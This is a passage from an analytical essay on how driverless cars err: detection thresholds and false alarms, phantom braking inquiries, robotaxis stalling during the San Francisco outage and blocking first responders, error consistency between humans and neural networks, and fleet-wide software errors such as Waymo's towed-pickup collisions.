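- a false detection, such as a shadow that it treats as a solid object;
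- an unresolved detection, in which it correctly detects something but cannot settle what that thing means for its next move, such as a traffic light showing no colour at all;
- a rule that it follows where people would improvise, such as staying behind a double-parked van because passing would mean crossing a solid line.

It is hard for a bystander to tell why a driverless car is hesitating. In December 2025 a Waymo car spent about 45 minutes at a small canal bridge in Venice, Los Angeles, edging forward and backing away while a Christmas boat parade passed underneath. The person who posted the video blamed the sensors. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Paralyzed By Venice Canal Parade* offers a different guess, that the car detected the boats under the bridge and treated them as possible traffic. Neither had the car's data. The cause matters to engineers because a better sensor would help with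 a false detection, but not with a car that has detected everything correctly and is waiting for permission to go.

### Why false alarms outnumber real obstacles

A perception system constantly classifies clusters of sensor readings that might be something to brake for, and nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose that one cluster in 10,000 is a real obstacle, and that the detector catches 99.9% of the real obstacles and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless clusters. Out of a million clusters, it would catch nearly all of the 100 real obstacles and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless clusters, so the car would brake falsely about ten times for each real obstacle.

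These numbers are invented, but any detector that looks for something rare has the same problem. Even if it detects nearly every real case and rarely mistakes a harmless one for real, it checks so many harmless cases that most of its alarms are false.

Engineers can change the balance in several ways. The table shows the effect of each on the same million candidates, assuming for simplicity that errors are independent.

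| Design | Real obstacles missed, out of 100 | False alarms | False alarms per real obstacle caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Stricter threshold (catches 99%, flags 0.01%) | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Looser threshold (catches 99.99%, flags 1%) | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Two sensors that must agree | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Two sensors, either of which can trigger braking | 0.0001 | 2,000 | 20 |
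| One sensor, three frames in a row | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

A detector gives each candidate obstacle a score, and the car reacts if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold requires no new hardware and does not improve the detector itself. In this example, it cuts false alarms tenfold but increases missed obstacles tenfold.

The effect of a second sensor depends on how the software combines the two. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, false alarms almost disappear, but misses double because a miss by either sensor prevents braking. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the car misses almost nothing but brakes falsely twice as often. The extra sensor also costs money and needs calibrating. In practice, the gains are much smaller than in the table because sensors often fail together. Heavy spray, for example, can cause errors in a camera and a lidar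 at once.

At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames takes a fifth of a second, in which a car at 65 mph travels 19 feet. The system would catch most of the 0.3 obstacles "missed" in the last row a few frames later, so the usual result is late braking. Uber's one-second pause in Tempe was an extreme form of this remedy, and at 44 mph the car traveled about 65 feet during it. Waiting works well against brief errors such as a stray reflection, but does little about a shadow that lies across the road in every frame.

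### Phantom braking

Drivers use the term "phantom braking" for sudden braking with nothing ahead. The best evidence comes from Level 2 cars, because their software involves the same trade-off and the supervising driver can report what was on the road.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla on 16 February 2022, after complaints from owners rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314. The inquiry covered about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is ordinary slowing, but losing 20 mph in one second would take close to the hardest braking that tyres allow.

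Many of the drivers described sunny roads with shadows on them, which points to false detections. Some of the data also lined up with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A shadow does not show up on radar, so a system that needed both sensors to agree would have ignored it. NHTSA does not call the switch the cause. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often the cars braked, because complaints also rose around a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage, all of which would have prompted owners to report.

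NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. It had identified no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. Tesla had issued software updates in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency adds that closing the inquiry does not mean it has ruled out a safety defect.

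False braking has a worse record in some Hondas. The Tesla inquiry covered cruise control and related features but not automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes hard to prevent a collision. NHTSA investigated Honda's emergency braking in the CR-V and Accord, and by April 2024 it had counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents possibly related to inadvertent activation. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, on the Honda Insight and Passport, lists 3 crashes and 8 injuries. Many of these reports are owners' allegations, but they still make it hard to treat false alarms as harmless.

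### Stopping when unsure

When a driverless car's system decides that it cannot continue safely, there is nobody to press the accelerator. The car falls back on what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which usually means slowing down, pulling over if possible, stopping and switching on the hazard lights. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a car that moves less is less likely to hit something. The paper also points out that this reasoning assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary car.

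That assumption is reasonable if the car stops at the kerb but much weaker if it stops in a traffic lane, which the engineering definition does not clearly rule out. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has pushed for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He says a car that pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably a Level 3 system, not Level 4.

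Many stops are meant to be short, because the car is waiting for remote assistance from staff elsewhere. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated the practice and published companies' replies, including a letter in which Waymo describes its arrangement. Agents respond to requests rather than watching the cars. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed alone. An agent looks at the scene and offers information or suggests a path, which the car's software can use or reject. An answer takes seconds on average, and the software usually resolves the ambiguity before the answer arrives.

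Companies differ in how much they let remote agents do. Tesla told Senator Markey its staff may take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo said its staff never drive the cars. All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, though Markey's office thinks a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. None disclosed how often agents intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

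Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, which is enough as long as few cars need help at once.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic lights were dark by noon. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. This worked well for several hours, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

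At some of those signals, however, a car would send a request for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to cross, and would stay where it was until it got a reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says the trouble began at about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual number and replies slowed down. Waymo does not explain in the filing why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. It was around sunset, so darkness may have made the junctions harder to read, but Waymo does not give that as a reason.

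Each car waits only a few seconds as long as agents can answer requests faster than they arrive. Once requests outpace the agents, the queue grows and waits lengthen quickly until the requests slow down. The waiting cars also held up traffic. Smith noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and suspected that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than a shortage of agents alone would.

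Waymo started returning some of its cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or call them back. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, later told city supervisors at a hearing in March 2026 that the company had not cancelled trips at once because it wanted riders to reach their destinations.

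Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops (almost two per car) that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo at first withheld the number of stops as confidential. It reasonably warns against reading too much into that number, since ordinary congestion or other people's erratic driving caused some of the stops. But the company also declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, which would be a better measure of the harm.

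The effects on emergency services are clearer. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. City staff struggled to get the cars moved because the same surge had slowed Waymo's phone line for first responders. The emergency management department called the line 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie had to contact Waymo's executives directly.

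Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He is right that perception worked, since the cars recognised that the lights were out. Still, the software made them wait in the road for an answer, and it could not detect that a precaution sensible for one car would block a street when hundreds took it together. A human driver at a dark junction may also hesitate, but will usually watch what the others do and then go.

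A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now alerts Waymo's staff, who can mark a region as blacked out so that the cars there ask for help less often. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* quotes Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, as saying that the company had learned to identify when the extra caution was no longer appropriate, so that a car could "trust its opinion and proceed" without a reply. The threshold trade-off applies here too, because cars that ask less will block fewer junctions but will occasionally cross when an agent would have told them to wait.

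The changes were specific to power cuts, and Waymo's cars have since blocked streets for other reasons. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, some San Francisco drivers were stuck behind them for more than three hours (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). Several ran out of battery in the gridlock, where tow trucks could not reach them. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its service in the city after cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Earlier in the year, the company had recalled its software because cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Stopping is safer for the passengers, but it leaves the car in the road.

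The same behaviour did little harm in a much smaller incident two weeks before the outage. On 6 December 2025, two empty Waymo cars touched at low speed on a congested dead-end street in San Francisco while at least one was making a multi-point turn. Both stopped, and a third Waymo could not get past. CarExpert's *Video shows why robotaxis won't be replacing regular drivers anytime soon* describes the scene as a standoff. Two human drivers would probably have checked their bumpers and moved aside within a minute or two. The Waymos stayed until the company's staff arrived and drove them to the depot, according to a company email to The Epoch Times quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The neighbours were annoyed, but staff were available and the blockage did not spread.

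### The price of a needless stop

Developers can defend this caution by arguing that a needless stop usually does less harm than a missed obstacle. The detector in the worked example gives ten false alarms for each real obstacle, so any one alarm has about a 1 in 11 chance of being real. Braking is still the better choice if ten needless stops do less harm than one collision. On a quiet street at 25 mph, ten stops would delay the car by a few seconds each and perhaps spill a drink, while hitting a pedestrian could kill them. The defence succeeds there, and would even with a hundred false alarms for each real obstacle.

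The case for stopping is weaker on a motorway. A driver travelling at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 340 feet to stop. A car stopped just beyond a bend may not be visible from that far away. Tesla's phantom braking caused no known collisions, but those cars only slowed, and a person was there to override them. A driverless car that stops completely has to move out of the lane by itself or wait for help.

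Waymo told Senator Markey that it had built a tool for moving a stopped car from a high-speed lane onto the adjacent shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, so covering 60 feet takes about 20 seconds. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Raising or lowering the threshold does not solve the motorway problem, because speed makes both errors more harmful. Failing to brake for a stalled truck at 65 mph is at least as bad as stopping for a shadow. Better detection helps, as does a gentler first response, in which the car slows gradually while it collects more frames. Stopping on the shoulder is also far safer than stopping in the lane, so the defence holds for cautious slowing and for pulling off the road, but not for stopping in fast traffic.

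Even a gentle stop at walking pace can be a harmful error when the car is in front of an ambulance. It can delay care for a patient whom the car's sensors cannot detect, and the comparison between braking and colliding leaves out that delay. Tandon and colleagues cite a shooting in Austin, Texas, that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. An automated car stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders steered it out of the way. Judged only on avoiding collisions, the car had behaved safely because it had hit nothing.

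Human drivers also block ambulances, sometimes because they panic. But most will break a traffic rule to make room, by mounting a kerb or edging through a red light, and they respond when a police officer shouts at them. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. The agency noted that human drivers who impede emergency crews can be fined or jailed.

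A new California rule will fine robotaxi companies whose stopped cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. The rule would cover a delay as long as the 40-minute one in San Francisco, but not delays of 30 minutes or less, even though an ambulance patient can die in far less time than that.

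## What would make an error different in kind

Real cases support both premises of the claim about machine errors, but it doesn't follow that these errors differ in kind from human ones. Teenage drivers make different errors from pensioners, and nobody calls these different kinds of error. The claim needs a test for when a difference counts as a difference in kind.

An error could differ in kind by at least four criteria: what caused it inside the driver, which situations produce it, what makes it more frequent, and how long it lasts. These criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same crash.

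### The cause inside the driver

By the first criterion, two errors differ in kind if different processes inside the drivers produced them. The Tempe crash is an unusually clear example, because a person and a computer failed to react to the same pedestrian in the same few seconds. The operator was looking at her phone, while the software ignored the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. The remedies also differ, since the operator needed to put her phone away and Uber needed to rewrite its code.

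This criterion is too easy to meet. Nothing in a computer closely resembles a brain, so every machine error has a different cause from every human error if the causes are described in enough detail. A loose enough description removes the difference. For example, "the driver had the evidence and did not act on it" fits both Uber's software and a motorist who looks straight at a motorcycle and pulls out in front of it.

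The most informative descriptions lie somewhere between the two, and at that level some machine errors resemble human ones more than others do. Drivers who overlook motorcycles seem to attend to what experience has taught them to expect. A detector trained on millions of cars and very few chains has also learned from what is common, so rarity helps explain both misses. It is much harder to find a human counterpart to a system that discards a pedestrian's position from a second ago because she now looks more like a cyclist. The cause matters a great deal for repairing an error, but it can't show whether the error differs in kind until someone has chosen a level of description.

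### Which situations produce the error

The second criterion is whether two drivers fail on the same occasions, regardless of the internal processes behind the failures. Two drivers could each misjudge three scenes in a hundred and have none of those scenes in common. Their accuracy would be identical, but learning to predict one driver's mistakes would not help anyone predict the other's.

Error consistency measures this. It is the extent to which two observers fail on the same cases, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

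κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers count as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong, even if one calls a dog a cat and the other calls it a chair. Expected agreement is how often they would agree, given their accuracy, if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 0 means that they share no more errors than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same cases.

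Suppose that a person judges 95% of scenes correctly and a machine judges 97% correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right in 0.95 × 0.97 = 92.15% of scenes and both wrong in 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15%, so expected agreement is 92.3%. If they actually agree on 93%, κ is (0.93 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.09. Over 1,000 scenes, the person makes 50 errors and the machine 30, and the number they share determines κ:

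| Errors in common, out of 1,000 scenes | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | −0.04 |
| 1.5 (chance) | 92.3% | 0 |
| 5 | 93.0% | 0.09 |
| 15 | 95.0% | 0.35 |
| 30 (all of the machine's errors) | 98.0% | 0.74 |

Even with 93% agreement, 25 of the machine's 30 errors were in scenes the person judged correctly. κ cannot reach 1 in this example because the person made 20 more errors than the machine, so their errors cannot all match.

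### Comparing people with image-recognition software

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied this measure to people and 16 convolutional neural networks, the standard image-recognition software of the 2010s. Each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The networks classified the same pictures. People and networks both get nearly all ordinary photographs right, which leaves few errors to compare, so the researchers also used line drawings, black silhouettes and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people each judged 1,280 cue-conflict images.

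On the cue-conflict images, people's errors had an average κ of 0.331 with other people's. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored only 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, a network built to imitate the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. The two networks made largely the same errors, and these were mostly not the errors people made. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.080 with people, so years of rising accuracy had not made networks' errors on these images any more like people's. On silhouettes, however, the more accurate networks did agree more with people.

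Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks were very probably using different strategies. They added that observers with the same strategy should fail on the same cases, but that shared failures don't prove a shared strategy.

These results are now old and come from even older networks. For newer models trained on images from across the web, *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45, on pictures unlike those in the models' training data. The paper calls the remaining differences "still quite large". The top of that range is higher than the κ between people measured in 2020, but that was on different pictures. The newer test doesn't measure how closely people agree with one another, because only one person judged each picture.

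Models resemble people less closely in chart reading. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared people with vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together, on six tests, using correlations instead of κ. On all six, the models' pattern of right and wrong answers matched people's far less well than people's patterns matched each other.

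*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) covers ten years of models that describe pictures in words. The models misidentified objects less often over that time, and the newest ones rarely left out an important object that they had recognised. Some odd mistakes remained, such as a Gemini model mistaking a lamp for a second gun. But models can make fewer errors without their errors becoming more like people's, as happened with AlexNet's successors. At most, these later results suggest that the overlap between model and human errors has probably grown from almost nothing to something modest.

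None of these scores measures driving. A person who sees a picture for a fifth of a second cannot look again, whereas a driver usually has several seconds and a moving view. Robotaxis also carry lidar, which measures distance without having to recognise an object's texture. Naming objects is also only part of driving. A car that brakes for a shape it cannot name has done the right thing, and Uber's software could have avoided the woman in Tempe, whatever label it gave her, if it had predicted where she was going.

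Estimating κ also requires many errors, and competent drivers make few. If two drivers each misjudged one scene in 100,000, independently of each other, they would both be wrong in one scene out of ten billion. Researchers couldn't estimate κ from ordinary traffic, so they would have to test people and software on the same deliberately difficult scenes.

### What makes the error more frequent

The third criterion is what would have to change to produce more of the same errors. With a human driver, a change in the driver's condition is enough, since alcohol or a night without sleep will raise the error rate on almost any road. Software runs as well at four in the morning as at noon, so the scene has to change for it to fail more often.

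In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes an early perception system his team tested that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently not included rain or construction zones, where people wear such clothing. Workers wear yellow to help human drivers notice them, but it made this system more likely to miss them.

Few other factors separate human errors from machine errors so clearly. Darkness, heavy spray and a parked van that blocks the view make it harder for both human drivers and software to detect hazards. Appearance affects people too, since they notice motorcycles less often than taxis, but different appearances cause trouble for software. Koopman argues that an edge case for software is anything scarce in the training data, whether or not a person would call it rare. His examples include heavy coats in summer and ice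 cream trucks in winter, though a person who had never seen an ice cream truck in the snow would still recognise one.

### How long the error lasts

The fourth criterion is whether the error persists after another look. A driver who glances at a phone misses whatever happens during the glance, but can respond after looking up. The operator in Tempe did look up, though too late. The car's sensors kept detecting the woman, yet for more than four seconds the software never predicted that she would enter the car's path, even as its label for her kept changing. Most people with an uninterrupted view of someone walking across the road would have corrected their first impression well within four seconds.

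Vision-language models often repeat their errors when asked to look again. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) had models list the objects in the same image several times, and calculated how strongly each object's result persisted. The scale ran from 0, where a model was equally likely to report any of the objects on each attempt, to 1, where it either always reported a given object or always missed it. The scores were 0.60 to 0.98 for real objects and 0.23 to 0.93 for objects that were not there. In most of the tests, asking a model to review its own list did not help, because it confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate. A second model was a better check because it shared only part of the first model's tendency to err.

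A moving car has an advantage over these models because it gets a new view with every frame, but new views help only if the error depends on the view. If the software in the Waymo car in Phoenix scored a wooden utility pole as harmless, the score would have stayed the same until Waymo changed it, however long the car faced the pole.

How long an error lasts separates people from machines less clearly than the Tempe crash suggests. A stray reflection may mislead a car for only a tenth of a second, while a driver who misunderstands who has priority at a junction may get it wrong every morning for years. Still, a passenger can usually correct the driver in a sentence, but a robotaxi's passenger can do little about a damage score.

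### What an attentive driver would have done

The claim concerns failures that an attentive person would not commit, so someone has to work out what an attentive person would do. Waymo (2022) calls its attentive-driver model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers reconstruct or invent a conflict, such as another driver running a red light.
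2. They put the simulated person in the automated car's place, at the same position and speed.
3. They start the clock when the other driver's behaviour first departs from what one would expect. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that real traffic often has no obvious moment at which a hazard begins, so the model treats a response as the result of surprising evidence building up.
4. After the calculated response time, the simulated person brakes, swerves left or swerves right. The engineers keep whichever gives the best result.

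The last step makes the human model look better than a real driver, who has to pick a direction without knowing how it will turn out. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) also acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no actual driver performs at this level, since everyone looks away from the road at times. To pass, Waymo's cars must do at least as well as the model across each group of similar scenarios, though not in every scenario.

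In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's system with the attentive-driver model in simulations of 16 conflicts taken from fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model prevented 10 and cut the risk by 84%. All the researchers worked for Waymo, and 16 cases is a small sample.

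The same results allow a rough estimate of error consistency. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's system did better than the model on injury risk in every case. It therefore can't have crashed where the model did not, so its four crashes must be among the model's six. The outcomes match in 14 of 16 cases (88%), compared with the 56% expected if the errors were unrelated, which gives a high κ of about 0.71. The estimate relies on a tiny sample and a modelled driver, but a large overlap makes sense because in these conflicts somebody else did something dangerous and the laws of motion limited everyone's options.

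*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests whether newer driving models react to an object inserted in their path. It classifies collisions as avoidable or unavoidable based on motion alone. A collision is unavoidable if no steady braking of up to 8 metres per second squared would have prevented it. With the object half a second ahead, 22% of the cases in one data set and 28% in the other were unavoidable, but none were at longer distances.

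The attentive-driver model therefore shows only whether, once a conflict had begun, an unimpaired person watching it could have avoided the collision from the same place and at the same speed. Waymo's tests with the model also cover only conflicts that another road user started. They exclude crashes such as a car driving into a utility pole in an empty alley, the sort that made people suspect a different kind of error.

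### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left. It was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. She reported minor injuries.

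According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected a pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. Using a model, Waymo calculates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

On these facts, the crash looks ordinary by all four criteria. The car responded to the girl at once, so no misreading persisted, and any machine error must have come earlier. A child running out from behind a tall vehicle is a well-known hazard for human drivers too, and higher speed or a worse view would raise the risk for any driver.

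Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, compares the automated car with a "careful and competent" driver, who would have slowed down before the girl was visible because it was drop-off time and children were about. He adds, in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. The attentive-driver model cannot test whether a person would have slowed down earlier, because it gives the simulated driver the speed the automated car was already going. NHTSA (2026) has opened an investigation into whether the car used appropriate caution, given the school, the other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

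Some arithmetic supports Koopman. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes as much road as stopping from just under 16 mph (17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9). If the car had still been doing 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet earlier, and had reacted and braked the same way, it would have stopped just short of the girl. By the same reasoning, the slower-reacting person in Waymo's model would have stopped in time from 10 mph. The speeds are approximate, but the extra 2 mph beforehand mattered about as much as the quick reaction.

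Koopman's contrast with a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit" doesn't quite fit. The car was 8 mph under the limit, although it had recently turned a corner and may have been speeding up. Plenty of parents would have passed that queue at 17 mph or more. From that speed, the car seems to have done better than an attentive driver would have, though perhaps worse overall than a careful one. Driving a little too fast past a school is a serious error, but human drivers often make it too.

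### Floodwater and parked fire engines

Driving into a flood can look like a clear machine failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and kept going. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* describes a car in San Antonio that entered a flooded lane around that date and was swept into a creek.

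People often drive into floodwater. The National Weather Service attributes nearly half of US flash flood deaths to vehicles, and says drivers often carry on because they believe they can make it. Six inches of water is enough to make most vehicles hard to control. In *Why take the risk?*, a survey about floodwater, two-thirds of participants said they would stop and assess the situation first, and 21% of those said they would then drive through anyway. These are stated intentions, and drivers in a hurry may well be less cautious.

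By the second criterion, the errors are similar, since human and machine drivers both sometimes drive into deep water across a road. The causes may differ. People underestimate the water or want to get home. Waymo left the cause blank in its recall filing, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the software misjudged the depth or set the wrong rule for deep water. Its interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, but did not change how the software handled deep water.

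More revealing evidence came a month later in Atlanta, where flooding began before the official flash flood advisory. A passenger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her Waymo pulled into a flooded church car park for safety, got stuck, and needed an agent's help to back out. About 15 minutes later, it drove onto a flooded road at normal speed. A person might well make the first mistake, but after getting stuck, most people would approach more floodwater very slowly, if at all. By the fourth criterion, the second error is much less human than the recall filing suggests, though the evidence is one passenger's account. Waymo had suspended service in six US cities by 25 May, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

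Parked emergency vehicles are a hard case for a different reason. People also hit them, often enough that every US state requires drivers to slow down or move over when passing them, and a bystander looking at the wreck could not tell a human error from a machine one. The third criterion can separate the two. A human driver who hits a fire engine may have been drunk, asleep or on the phone, and would probably have steered around it otherwise. Some radar-based driver-assistance systems discard reflections from stationary objects, because most such reflections come from signs and bridges. A system like this could hit a fire engine while working as designed.

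### A matter of degree or a real divide

On one reading of these cases, "in kind" just means "very different". Error consistency is measured on a scale, with no point where one kind of error ends and another begins. People scored only 0.331 with one another on the cue-conflict images, so human errors are not uniform either. The four criteria also give different results for the same error. The floodwater error looks human when judged by the situation, but less so when judged by how long it lasts. Koopman, a critic of the industry's excuses, also grants that "humans have edge cases too".

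Koopman nonetheless sees a difference in how people and machines handle situations they have never met. People can often extrapolate from a good understanding of how the world works. Failing that, they sense that something is wrong and slow down to gain time. Machine learning, he thinks, has no common sense and tends to be overconfident in these situations. He compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The objects are the same in both scenes, but a driver stops, lets the pedestrian cross and goes in the first, and waits until the worker turns the sign round in the second. Someone who understands what the worker is doing needs no special training for this, whereas a system that has learned only the separate objects may go at the wrong moment.

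The view that machines don't understand what they perceive explains the strangest cases well. A driver who understood what had just happened would not have pulled over with a woman under the car, as Cruise's vehicle did, and someone who knew what a utility pole is would not have treated it as harmless. This view also explains why new problems keep appearing after each repair. The Star describes Waymo's cars as repeatedly meeting situations that they have "no script to handle".

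But this distinction is too sharp to hold in general. Automated cars sometimes detect their own uncertainty, which is why they stopped at dark traffic lights in San Francisco and requested help. People who understand the world well still drive into floods. Developers can also narrow the gap one case at a time. In Uber's simulation, the revised software stopped for the woman in Tempe, though no one had given it a general understanding of pedestrians.

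It seems more accurate to apply "different in kind" to particular errors than to drivers. The label is fair when an error occurs in a scene that a sober, attentive person would find easy, and persists even though the evidence is in plain view. The Tempe software's errors, the Phoenix pole crash and the San Francisco dragging all meet that test. The Santa Monica crash does not, and the flood cases fall somewhere in between.

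## One error repeated across many cars

The four criteria apply to one driver at a time, but a robotaxi company runs thousands of cars on the same software. If that software makes an error in one scene, it will probably make the same error in similar scenes, in any car and any city, until somebody changes the code. A shared error is one that many cars make in the same situation because they run the same software.

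Human drivers' lapses are mostly independent of each other. A driver who looks down at a phone doesn't make the driver in the next lane less attentive. But human errors can also share a cause. More people drive drunk on a holiday weekend than on an ordinary Tuesday, fog hides stopped traffic from everyone on the same road, and a badly designed junction can mislead drivers for years. The stop sign hidden by leaves in the federal crash survey would have misled almost anyone.

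An invented example shows how the two patterns differ. Three groups of drivers each misjudge one scene in 1,000 on average, but their errors fall in different places:

| Group | Where the errors fall | Chance that the next driver errs in the same scene, once one has | Expected errors among the next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with separate lapses | Anywhere, at random | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| People with a common cause | Only in hard scenes (1 in 50), where each driver has a 5% chance of error | 5% | 0.5 |
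| Cars on one software version | Always in one scene out of 1,000, never in the rest | 100% | 10 |

Anyone who counted errors over many scattered trips would find the three groups equally safe. The difference appears only when several vehicles meet the same scene. Real fleets lie somewhere between the last two rows, because light, distance and lane position vary from car to car. Companies also install new software in stages, so a fleet may run more than one version for a while.

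### Two collisions with one pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

The Autopian's *Two Self-Driving Waymo Taxis Get Confused By A Pickup Being Towed Backwards* quotes Waymo's explanation that the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions, and that the software "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". The error was in predicting the pickup's movement, not in detecting it. Vehicles nearly always travel the way they face, so the software may have predicted that the pickup would move in a direction it could not go, though Waymo has not said so.

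An editor's note in the article claims, probably too strongly, that no human driver would have been confused, because everyone has seen a towed car. *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024) reports that Waymo told regulators the tow truck was improperly driving straight along a shared turn lane. A careless driver might have clipped a load that stuck out into the next lane, but two drivers would be much less likely to do so within minutes of each other. If each independently had a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the pickup, both would hit it once in 10,000 such encounters.

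Waymo began installing a correction on 20 December, and NHTSA confirms that every affected car had it by 12 January 2024, about a month after the collisions. The recall of 444 vehicles followed in February. A taxi firm could warn 444 human drivers about backwards-facing pickup trucks in an afternoon, but it could not ensure that they all remembered the warning. But Waymo kept its service running, so for nine days after the collisions every car on the road was still liable to make the same mistake.

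### School buses and a bad update

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus, is swung out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for buses and then driving on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an old feature that did not cause the problem until Waymo changed another part of the software.

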